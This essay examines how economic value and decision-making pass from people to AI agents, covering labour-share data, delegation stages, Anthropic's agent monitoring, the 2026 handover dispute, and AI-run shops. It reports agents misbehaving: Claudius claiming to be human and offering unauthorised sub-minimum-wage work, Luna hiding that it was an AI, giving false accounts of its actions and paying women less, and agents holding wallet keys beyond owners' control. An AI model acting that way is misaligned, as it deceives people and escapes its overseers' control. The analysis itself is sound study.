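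The evidence from art and music is mixed. Most people say they would pay more for human-made work, but people often choose the AI version when the works aren't labeled. Live performers have so far been the artists safest from displacement. Demand for human services will therefore probably last longest where customers can see the person, as in a concert hall or a nursery. Since every displaced worker could look for work there, these jobs will pay well only if customers spend a large enough share of their income on them.

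### The labour share in 2026

The American labour share is at or near its lowest level on record. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) measures it as the part of business output that workers receive as pay and benefits, and put it at 53.8% in the last quarter of 2025. By the third quarter of 2026 it was 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (The Tribune, *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026*, 2026). The bureau first estimated the second-quarter share at 52.8% (*Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, 2026), but it must since have revised that figure upwards. The Commerce Department divides pay and benefits by the income of the whole economy, which gives a share of 49.6% for the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 may be the only year since 1929 with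 a figure below half.

Pay can rise even as workers' share of output falls. Over the year to the third quarter, hourly pay rose by 1.0% after inflation and output per hour by 2.1%, so workers could buy slightly more while receiving a smaller part of what they produced. The record does not show that AI is responsible for the lower share, which was already falling in the 2000s and also moves with profits, interest rates and the mix of industries.

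*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's own institute, describes three paths to 2030 but gives no probabilities for them. On the modest path, AI makes the economy 1.6% larger than it would otherwise have been. On the extreme path, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and the economy is 32% larger. Labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, using a broader definition than official figures do. Pay in cognitive jobs, such as management, sales and office work, is 11.5% lower than without AI, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Pay in all other jobs, such as construction, is 34% higher.

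The 34% figure depends on Korinek and colleagues' assumption that physical automation won't advance rapidly, which is the main reason they stop at 2030. They also leave out the chance that unemployed people spend less and so put others out of work, the spiral that causes the AI slump in the fictional Citrini memo. In their survey of 10,980 American adults, the median respondent expected changes close to the middle path, on which the economy is about 8% larger.

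The official labour share has fallen by 0.8 points since the end of 2025. That pace is far too slow for a 15-point loss by 2030, but almost all the difference between the three paths appears after 2027, so the 2026 figures fit the modest path and the beginning of the extreme one about equally well.

### Income from owning capital

In Korinek and Suh's model, nobody becomes poor when wages collapse, because a single household does all the work and owns all the machines, and its profits rise by more than its wages fall. In reality, how badly falling wages hurt people will depend on who owns the machines, the computing power and the land.

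On the extreme path, the economy has $132 of income for every $100 it would have had without AI. Workers as a whole receive $59.40 instead of $60, and owners of capital receive $72.60 instead of $40, a rise of about 81%. An office worker who would have had $80,000 in wages and $4,000 in dividends loses $9,200 in wages. If her dividends grew as fast as capital income overall, they would bring in an extra $3,240. To break even, she would need to start with about $11,400 in dividends instead of $4,000. In practice she would need more, because some of the new capital income goes to people who paid for new data centres and machines.

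The gains on this path are large enough for the owners to compensate everyone who loses. Restrepo suggests either paying a universal income or treating computing as a public resource, like land, and sharing the income from it. Both would sacrifice less output than holding back AI to protect wages. Korinek and Suh find that a government could keep wages growing by limiting automation, but that the economy would eventually lose almost all the output it could have had.

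Transfers also need a source of revenue and a government willing to keep paying. Income tax brings in less as wages shrink, so the money would have to come from capital, land or AI use, for example through token taxes. People who live on transfers would depend on a state that no longer needed their work, as citizens of oil-funded rentier states already do. Owning a share of the computing power gives a firmer claim to income, but only people who have savings now can buy one before their wages fall.

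## How decisions pass from people to AI agents

Shareholders whose wages fall still have influence over the economy as long as people run the companies they own. That influence shrinks when a company hands its decisions to AI agents, which can happen while wages are still rising. Companies usually delegate in steps, and people decide a little less at each step.

### The steps of delegation

Suppose Hammer Co. buys steel every week and gives its purchasing manager an agent to help. Its authority could grow as follows:

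1. The agent advises. It compares suppliers, and the manager picks one and places the order.
2. The agent drafts for approval. It fills in the order, but nothing happens until the manager approves it.
3. The agent acts unless vetoed. It tells the manager what it is about to buy and goes ahead if she hasn't objected by noon.
4. The agent acts alone. It buys the steel, and the manager may see a summary at the end of the month.

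The biggest change comes when the agent stops waiting for approval and places orders unless the manager vetoes them. If she falls ill, the steel still arrives, and it may take weeks for anyone to realise that no person decided to buy it. When the agent could only draft orders, the factory would have run out of steel and somebody would have noticed.

One job can be at several steps at once. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Similarly, Hammer Co.'s manager might decide that the factory needs ten tonnes of steel and leave the supplier and the price to the agent. Such choices can matter a great deal, because an agent that always picks the cheapest supplier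 could leave the company dependent on one steelworks without anyone having decided that.

### Why organisations take the next step

Some decisions must be made too quickly for a person to be consulted. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, give the example of a driverless car that has a split second to avoid an accident. Human time is also a limit in offices, where decisions are less urgent. A manager who needs two minutes to approve each order can approve 240 in an eight-hour day, however many an AI agent can draft.

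Anthropic has this problem on a much larger scale. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and the company analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Reviewing each decision for one second would have taken more than 1,500 people working full time. Instead, monitoring software checks every action before it happens and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system reviews the agents' work afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated checks, and people see about 50 of those transcripts.

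Good results also make human review look wasteful. Suppose the purchasing manager reviews 1,000 orders a year, which takes $20,000 worth of her time. The agent gets 20 of them wrong, and each wrong order costs $2,000. If she catches 90% of the mistakes, her reviews save $36,000, more than they cost. If a better agent makes only ten mistakes, her reviews save $18,000, less than they cost, and Hammer Co. has a reason to stop the reviews.

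Her reviews would also save only $18,000 if the agent stayed the same but she caught just 45% of its mistakes. This could happen because she no longer chooses suppliers herself and so gets less practice at judging them. Both changes can happen at once, since a better agent gives her fewer mistakes to learn from. The calculation leaves out what Hammer Co. would lose if the agent failed and nobody remembered how to buy steel.

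Losing a skill does not always mean losing control. *Who's in Charge?*, the study of AI assistants, gives the example of people who have GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars, but are no less able to go where they want. On its account, deskilling disempowers people only if they needed the lost skill to see their situation accurately, judge what matters to them or act on it. The purchasing manager can safely forget how to fill in an order form, but not how to recognise an unreliable supplier. How quickly that kind of judgement fades affects whether the company should keep her reviews. The fall from 90% to 45% in the share of mistakes she catches is an invented figure. If she still caught 80% of the original 20 mistakes, her reviews would save $32,000 and the company should keep them.

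Competition pushes firms in the same direction. In *The Silent Consensus*, an essay on OpenAI's website that gives his own views, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, imagines a firm whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than people can, even with AI's help. If people only slow such a firm down, he argues, its managers and owners have a powerful incentive to hand over control. This argument applies only once people do nothing but slow the firm down. While the manager's reviews save $36,000 and cost $20,000, a rival that drops its own reviews loses money, so competition also works against firms that delegate too early.

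The most direct evidence that people manually approve less of an agent's work as they gain experience comes from programmers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the longer people had used Claude Code, the more often they let it run without manual approval. Claude also worked longer without stopping, with the longest 0.1% of its turns lasting more than 45 minutes in early January, up from less than 25 minutes in late September.

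These users may have seen that the agent was reliable, but people who trusted it from the start may also have been more likely to keep using it. Programmers can usually undo a bad change, so their behavior is a poor guide to how quickly a hospital or a bank would give up approvals. The figures also don't show how carefully people read the actions they still approve by hand. Anthropic argues that requiring approval for every action adds friction without necessarily adding safety, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells the agent, but the argument is plausible if most people click "approve" without reading.

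### Delegation inside an AI company

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. The definition doesn't distinguish between a supervisor who has to approve the result and one who merely could have objected, so the 26% may cover more than one step of delegation. Claude at least collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work, and did none of it fully autonomously.

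The estimate also relies on Claude's judgement of its own work. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into several hundred categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. If that model rated tasks as more automated than they were, the true share is below 26%. The rise since February is more trustworthy than the 26% figure, provided that the model overrated both months equally.

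Supervisors may also leave more of the planning to Claude in future. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them, saying the evidence could help other developers. The LessWrong essay *machine organizations* describes one possible outcome, an "implicit handoff", in which a company uses its own model so widely that outsiders can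 no longer tell how it works.

### RAND's model of decision-making power

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, propose a way to track such changes before they become irreversible. Their report for RAND, an American policy research institute, uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make joint decisions. Its central idea is the decisive coalition, a group whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive without any one of its members. Moon and Boudreaux propose three things to measure:

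- the distribution of decisive coalitions, or which groups can settle a decision;
- the size of the minimal ones;
- their composition, including how many of their members are people.

They also describe three ways people can lose power. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems join the groups that decide. In agenda control, AI systems shape which options reach the people who decide.

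Suppose a committee of five people decides by majority vote which projects Hammer Co. invests in. Any three members can settle a decision, so there are ten minimal coalitions, one for each possible trio. If the company cuts the committee to three people to save time, two of them are enough. That is disenfranchisement, and no AI has voted. If the company instead keeps five seats and gives some of them to AI agents, the ten trios change as follows:

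| AI seats | Trios of people only | Mixed trios | Trios of AI agents only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

On a five-member committee with two AI agents, every majority includes at least one person, but the people can form a majority without an agent only if all three agree. If the two agents run on the same model and always vote alike, their side wins unless all three people vote against it. If the people vote independently and are each equally likely to vote for or against a project, the agents are on the winning side 87.5% of the time. On a committee of five people who vote this way, each member is on the winning side only about 69% of the time.

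When AI agents hold three of the five seats, they can decide without the two people. If the agents run on different models and often disagree, the people still settle many votes. If the agents always vote alike, they decide everything, and it makes no difference how the people vote. The rules still allow ten winning trios, but nine of them need an agent to vote with a person against at least one other agent, which never happens, so in practice only the three agents together can decide a vote. Anyone who measures power by counting seats would miss this and treat the third AI seat as no bigger a step than the second.

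The end state of Moon and Boudreaux's model is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices. This condition also describes a company whose founder decides everything, and a jury that must be unanimous, because its only decisive coalition is the whole jury. The number of coalitions is therefore a poor measure of human control unless one also considers who belongs to them.

In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not be able to leave this end state. The AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from many connected institutions would be expensive and complicated. On the Hammer Co. committee, the two people could not vote the agents out, since that too would take three votes, but the owner could still dissolve the committee. The loss of control would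 become permanent only if those with power over the committee had also handed over their decisions or no longer dared to overrule it.

### Control over the options

Agents can have a large influence on a decision without having a vote. Suppose Hammer Co.'s staff submit 200 proposals for new projects and an agent picks three for the five-person committee to consider. The agent is choosing one of about 1.3 million possible shortlists. If it ranks proposals by how much they save in the first year, the committee may see three plans to automate the warehouse and none to train apprentices. All five members could vote for the same plan and believe they had decided freely.

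*Towards Selection as Power* (2026) distinguishes the authority to select options from the authority to act on them. An agent that selects can leave out acceptable options, rank some above others and write the reasons given for each. A person who can veto every action can reject what the agent proposes but can't choose an option it left out. An agent that only advises on investments may therefore have more power than one that buys paper clips on its own.

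A human assistant who sorted the 200 proposals would have the same kind of power, and the committee may not have had time to read them all anyway. But human assistants differ from one another, even within one company, whereas one popular model could apply the same preferences at thousands of companies. The committee can also check the agent's selection by reading ten of the 197 rejected proposals at random. If it would have preferred 20 of the 197 to the ones it saw, the sample would include at least one of those 20 about two times in three.

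Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many kinds of decision a system handles. The override rate is misleading when an agent chooses the options, because a committee that always picks one of its three suggestions never overrides anything. The rate can also fall either because the agent improves or because people stop checking its work. A company could find out which by mixing a few deliberately bad recommendations in with the real ones and counting how many its staff reject. Boudreaux himself writes down his own ideas before he asks a model anything, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him.

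### Personal decisions

People also delegate decisions about their own lives. *Who's in Charge?* looked for this in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. Two of its researchers also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The paper counts a person as disempowered in a given situation to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really her own or her actions go against her values. For example, a resident might be deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant could lead her to believe the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into putting jobs before wildlife, or write a public comment for her that misstates her view.

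A person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the potential for each of the three kinds in each relevant conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a severe case of distorted action, for example, the user hands over many decisions in several areas of life.

About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. Severe potential of the other two kinds was rarer, though each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. The researchers calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but in less than 1% of those about software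 development, which made up about 40% of use.

In some conversations about relationships, users asked Claude 50 to 100 times or more what to write to a partner, and Claude gave them exact wording and told them when to send it. Some users who sent these messages later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Researchers found signs that a user had acted out of line with their values in 0.018% of conversations, and signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048%. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice have little reason to go back and tell it.

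The percentages make the ratings look more precise than they are. Claude's ratings were within one level of a human rater's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so a rating of "mild" would be within one level if the person had chosen "none", "mild" or "moderate". The study also can't show whether handing over a decision was a mistake, since people reasonably rely on others, such as doctors, for decisions they can't make well themselves.

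Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Companies train their models partly on what users like, so they could unintentionally make the problem worse. The share of such conversations in user feedback also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, and the kinds of people who send feedback may have changed. Unlike the two people on the Hammer Co. committee, most of these users can take their decisions back whenever they want, unless they have come to depend on the assistant.

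### The case for handing over decisions

Supporters of delegation often argue that once statistics show driverless cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less, if at all. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and others extend this reasoning to other fields. In their view, if AI proves better than people at curing diseases or averting disasters, it would be unreasonable, and perhaps wrong, for people to insist on keeping those decisions.

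The argument is strongest where people agree on what counts as a good result and can measure it, as they can with crashes per mile for driverless cars. The passenger also still decides where the car goes. Members of Hammer Co.'s committee may disagree about whether the company exists to make money, to employ people in the town or to make the best hammers. If an agent predicts profits better than they do, they have good reason to ask for its forecast, but forecasting skill doesn't qualify it to choose between those aims.

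### The dispute of November 2026

The leaders of the largest AI companies disagreed publicly on this question in November 2026. In his essay of 18 November, Ball called the view that people will stop running the economy, and perhaps everything else, the "silent consensus". On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said earlier that month that people needed to stay in control and called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

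Mills reported in Axios on 25 November that these remarks were aimed at Anthropic. According to people familiar with the company's internal discussions, some of its employees agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. She also quoted Amodei as saying in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over". He had also said that people should stay in charge in many other cases, even if they make worse decisions than AI would.

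Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Advocates of autocracy have always claimed it makes better and faster decisions than democracy, he wrote, and the case against them "applies word for word against governance by AI". NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reprints much of the post. Amodei also distinguished AI that governs from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. Axios stood by its report, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

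Amodei's distinction is clear at the extremes, but it doesn't rule out a gradual handover. Managers at Hammer Co. could delegate purchasing to AI, then hiring, then the choice of projects, each for good reasons, until no person is deciding much, even though nobody ever decided that AI should govern the company. Some of Amodei's own examples are also hard to classify. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people. He added that the systems' judgement could derive from human values, but deciding who gets what is a large part of governing.

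He accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without building different products, and said all the AI companies are building products that automate increasingly complex work. The companies also had commercial reasons for what they said. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, Anthropic's shares had begun trading a week earlier, and some executives feared that talk of handing over decisions would worsen a public backlash.

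On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that any company has a workable plan for staying in control. In *Being Against Handoverism*, he argues that AI leaders know handing control to AI is unpopular but have nothing better to offer, and that the only alternative he knows of that is no worse is not building superintelligent AI. The computer scientist Boaz Barak proposes that people use trustworthy AI systems to monitor the others and keep dangerous ones too weak to do great harm. Mowshowitz objects that this would require a cap on the pace of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set one.

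Amodei accepted one limit, writing that Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude still does no research fully autonomously, but the share of research it leads under supervision grew from under 1% to 26% in six months. Amodei didn't say how much autonomy would be too much, or whether that share would be too high at 60% or 90%.

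## AI agents as managers, employers and owners

If the agent that buys steel for Hammer Co. also ran the warehouse, it would make decisions about people as well as purchases. Control over a warehouse worker consists of four powers: assigning her work, judging it, setting her pay or dismissing her, and owning the building, the stock and the bank account. Ownership matters most, because an owner who dislikes how a manager treats the staff can replace the manager or close the warehouse.

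The table shows who holds each power in ride-hailing, in warehouses that track workers' speed, and at Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco that an AI agent called Luna has managed since April 2026.

| Power | Ride-hailing app | Warehouse with speed tracking | Andon Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning work | Software offers trips | Software directs workers to items | Agent sets shifts and tasks |
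| Judging work | Passengers rate drivers and software averages the ratings | Software measures speed | Agent, using messages and cameras |
| Setting pay or dismissing | Software sets fares; software or staff block accounts | Managers, often using the software's reports | Agent set pay and recommended a dismissal, which people carried out |
| Owning the assets | The company, except for drivers' cars | The company | Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents |

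### Ride-hailing and warehouse software

Algorithmic management is the use of software to direct and assess workers. A ride-hailing app, for example, offers a driver a trip, shows him the fare and collects the passenger's rating. If his average rating falls too low, the company can block his account, ending his income from the app. Suppose the company blocks drivers whose average over their last 100 trips is below 4.6 out of 5. A driver with 90 five-star and ten one-star ratings averages exactly 4.6, so he would lose his account if just one of the five-star ratings had been a one-star rating. The company can't tell from the average whether he drove badly or his passengers were annoyed about traffic.

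In many warehouses, a handheld scanner records each item a worker picks, so software can track her speed and pauses. The effect on her depends on the kind of target. If the company warns anyone who picks fewer than 80 items an hour, everyone can meet the target. If it warns the slowest tenth every month, some workers get a warning however hard everyone works, and the standard rises as the slowest leave. People in the company choose the target, and the software applies it to thousands of workers at once.

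The European Union's data protection law already restricts serious decisions about people that software makes alone. The Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, goes further for people who find work through apps. Its aims include human oversight of algorithmic management, according to Ius Laboris' *EU Platform Work Directive*, and it requires a person to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. This helps the worker only if that person has time to examine the case and is willing to disagree with the software.

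The directive also presumes that a platform that controls people's work is their employer, unless the platform proves otherwise. Earlier drafts listed specific signs of control, but *A window of opportunity at risk*, an article on Germany's plans for the directive, explains that the final text leaves the conditions largely to member states. A driver could count as an employee in one country and as self-employed in another while using the same app. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Hungary had not started when the law firm CMS wrote *From gig to guarantee*, some time before the deadline. The directive does not cover a warehouse's own employees, because they don't get their work through a platform.

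### Project Vend

Ride-hailing and warehouse software mostly applies rules that people have written. An agent built on a language model can also write the rules, choose the staff and spend the money. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs tested how well an agent could do this by letting a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and answered customers on Slack. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop and, without telling Claudius, acted as its wholesaler.

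Claudius had instructions to make a profit, and a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, but it lost money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how:

- A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind.
- It bought metal cubes, which had become a craze in the office, and sold them for less than it had paid.
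- It gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all its customers. When someone pointed this out, it announced an end to discount codes, then brought them back within days.
- For a time it told customers to send money to an account that did not exist.
- It claimed to be a person and promised to deliver goods in a blue blazer and a red tie.

In a second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave Claudius software for tracking customers and costs, and added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as its chief executive. The shop expanded to New York and London and largely stopped having weeks with a loss. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Seymour approved about eight times as many requests to treat customers leniently as it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic suspects the business improved in spite of its chief executive. Both agents ran on the same model, so Seymour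 shared many of Claudius's weaknesses.

Making Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them helped more, as did customers getting tired of asking for discounts. Wall Street Journal reporters were more persistent when they tested the system in their newsroom. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that they talked it into giving away its entire stock and that it went bankrupt.

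After a report of shoplifting, Claudius also tried to become an employer, offering a staff member work as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It withdrew the offer when another employee pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone. Claudius couldn't pay for anything itself, so a person checked every purchase. During a vote on a name for the new chief executive agent, one employee convinced Claudius that the staff had elected a colleague as chief executive. The people running the experiment stepped in and gave the job to the agent, Seymour, as planned. The owners kept the final say, but in daily business customers often had more power than Claudius or the owners, because Claudius tended to agree to whatever customers asked. Anthropic attributes this to the model's training to be helpful.

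### Andon Market

Andon Labs then tried the same idea with a real shop and employees. It signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. Luna, another agent built on Claude, received $100,000, a corporate card and instructions to make a profit. The founders expect AI-run businesses to come anyway and want to run them first to study them, according to a blog post quoted in Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna chose the stock, found painters online, gave them instructions by phone and paid them. It advertised jobs and held about 20 interviews of five to 15 minutes with its camera off, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). It didn't always tell candidates it was an AI, and it rejected computer science and physics students because they had never worked in a shop.

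The shop has not made a profit. Luna calculated that it needed to take in about $500 a day to break even, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian report. That is $15,000 a month, half of which would go to rent. After five months the balance had fallen to $61,186, according to the newsletter LobsterBlog. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* puts the loss at $62,000, but this is probably the remaining balance, which would make the loss about $39,000. At that rate the money would last about eight more months, while the lease has more than two years to run. The lease costs $270,000 over three years, and Andon Labs has to pay it whatever happens to Luna's budget.

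Luna was mostly too lenient as a boss. Entrepreneur reports that it approved every request for time off, even when this left nobody to open the shop, and excused all 27 late arrivals. It also posted an employee's salary in a public channel and messaged staff late at night. One employee reported having to "boss the boss more than in a normal situation."

Other reports describe problems with Luna's management. According to *SUCCESS* magazine, Luna tightened the staff handbook after security cameras showed an employee looking at a phone during a slow hour. The magazine also reports that Luna paid women $2 an hour less than a man. With so few employees, the gap could reflect experience or the order of hiring, but an employer would still have to justify it. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press reports, adds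 that Luna gave false accounts of its actions and mistakenly tried to hire someone in Afghanistan.

In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to dismiss an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. It called this the first such case "to our knowledge", according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), although ride-hailing companies had used software to cut off drivers for years. Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* quotes the shop's messages, which show how the decision came about:

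1. Luna wrote a handbook under which three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days could lead to a written warning, and further lateness to dismissal.
2. It stopped applying the handbook and excused each late arrival.
3. Andon Labs asked it to search its memory for the rules. Luna found them and proposed a verbal warning, because it had no earlier formal step on file.
4. Andon Labs told it that formal conversations with the employee had already taken place. Luna then recommended dismissal.
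5. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had issued warnings for months, which seems to conflict with Luna's message that it had none on file. Either way, people raised the problem, supplied the decisive fact and ended the contract, and Luna only applied a rule it had written. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson concluded that a human boss would have acted much sooner.

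The employees had protection because Andon Labs was their legal employer and guaranteed their pay. Monitoring software also alerted staff when Luna broke its instructions. A chain that used agents to save money might keep neither safeguard. Petersson told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, that Andon Labs' café in Sweden had passed a labour inspection. He guessed that AI could run a company like Walmart in about two years and health care in five. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, reports that the café's agent had by then ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. Better models may stop making such mistakes, though leniency has persisted. In July an employee who had promised to be half an hour late opened the San Francisco shop 91 minutes late, and Luna, then running on Claude Fable 5, recorded "no issue".

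Petersson expects senior executives to keep their jobs but doubts that a future chief operating officer will have many colleagues. If he is right, agents would mainly replace the managers between the owners and the remaining workers. The owners would then have fewer people who could refuse an order or tell them something had gone wrong.

### Controlling money without owning it

Under the law, humans and legal persons, such as companies, can own property. Software is neither, so Luna cannot own a candle, sign a lease in its own name or be sued. If it orders 500 candles with the company's card, the company owns the candles and owes the money.

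An agent can still control a company that owns things. For example, a person could set up a limited liability company, give the agent access to its bank account and commit in the founding documents to following the agent's decisions. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a disagreement among legal scholars about whether this should be possible. Shawn Bayern has argued that software can control a company through such private arrangements, while Lynn LoPucki wants lawmakers to ban companies run by algorithms because he thinks they would mainly serve criminals. Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be human, but Wyoming and Tennessee recognise decentralised autonomous organisations, whose members can let an algorithm run the organisation. In Wyoming, the founders of an ordinary limited liability company don't have to name its owners in the public filing.

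A cryptocurrency wallet doesn't require a company. Anyone who has the wallet's private key, a long secret number, can spend the money in it, and the network doesn't check whether a person or a program is using the key. If someone puts $10,000 of Bitcoin into a wallet and lets an agent create the key, the money may still legally be theirs, but they can't spend it without the agent. They could stop paying for the computing the agent runs on, but if the agent paid that bill from the wallet, they would lose this control too and own the money in name only.

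### The A-corp proposal

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company for agents, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp. Like an ordinary company, it could own property, make contracts and go to court. AI agents would run it, but people would own it, and a public register would name them. The owner would give a managing agent a digital key, and the A-corp would be legally bound only by actions that carry its certificate. The managing agent could issue narrower permissions to other agents. If Hammer Co. used an A-corp for purchasing, one agent might have permission to spend up to $10,000 on steel before the end of the year and another only to read price lists. A supplier could check an agent's permission before accepting an order.

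The proposal is meant to make every action traceable to a responsible person, which is difficult today because an agent can start copies of itself that then consult agents from other companies. It is also meant to give agents a reason to behave. Agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, so an A-corp that had to pay damages would be less able to pursue its goals. Arbel and colleagues think the managing agents would therefore avoid harm and share control only with agents they trusted. A-corps that failed to do so would run out of money and disappear.

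Limited liability weakens the first purpose. Suppose an A-corp with $10,000 in assets takes an action with a 1% chance of causing $1 million of damage. The expected damage is $10,000, but the owner can lose only the A-corp's $10,000, so her expected loss is $100. She has no financial reason to spend $500 on a precaution that would prevent the damage. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can sometimes make owners pay personally, and they would accept unlimited liability if experience showed it was necessary.

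The second purpose depends on agents responding to the threat of losing money. Claudius responded poorly and kept selling below cost despite the warning about bankruptcy. Later models managed money better, but an agent whose only goal is to finish today's order might do nothing to keep the company from failing next month. Competition would remove A-corps that waste money, but the survivors would be the ones best at keeping resources, whether or not they were useful to people.

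One objection to A-corps is that they would speed up gradual disempowerment, because successful ones would accumulate wealth until AI agents controlled much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues answer that without A-corps, the profits from automation may well go to the few companies that build the AI. Governments could tax A-corps and pay the money to people who lose their jobs. Such taxes might do less harm than taxes on people's wages, because agents may not respond by working less. Voters could also keep A-corps out of critical industries, or let them grow only if they had a good record.

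The answer is strongest on ownership, since a register of human owners would improve on an anonymous company or a wallet to which only an agent holds the key. It is weaker on control, because the taxes and limits all require governments that still respond to voters, and wealthy A-corps could lobby against these measures as companies do now. An owner could also take out all the money and close her A-corp, but she would have little reason to if it earned well. Arbel and colleagues suggest that she might let its agents spend some of the profits on goals of their own, as a kind of salary.

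## Whether lost economic value becomes lost political power

Governments could tax automated companies and limit their growth, but only if they still answered to people who earn little or nothing. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they would. States now need citizens to pay taxes, staff government offices, serve in the army and obey most laws voluntarily. A state that got its income from AI and used AI officials would need citizens much less.

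Suppose a government spends $10,000 on a child's schooling, which raises her lifetime earnings by $50,000. At a tax rate of 30%, the treasury gets back $15,000, so even a finance minister who cares only about revenue would fund the schooling. If AI lowers wages until the same schooling adds only $20,000, the treasury gets back $6,000 and loses $4,000 on each child. Voters may still want schools, but the minister no longer has a financial reason to fund them.

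### Explicit control and implicit alignment

Voters exercise explicit control when they demand schools. A minister's interest in tax revenue is implicit alignment, because it leads the government to serve children even if nobody asks it to. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit alignment matters more, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

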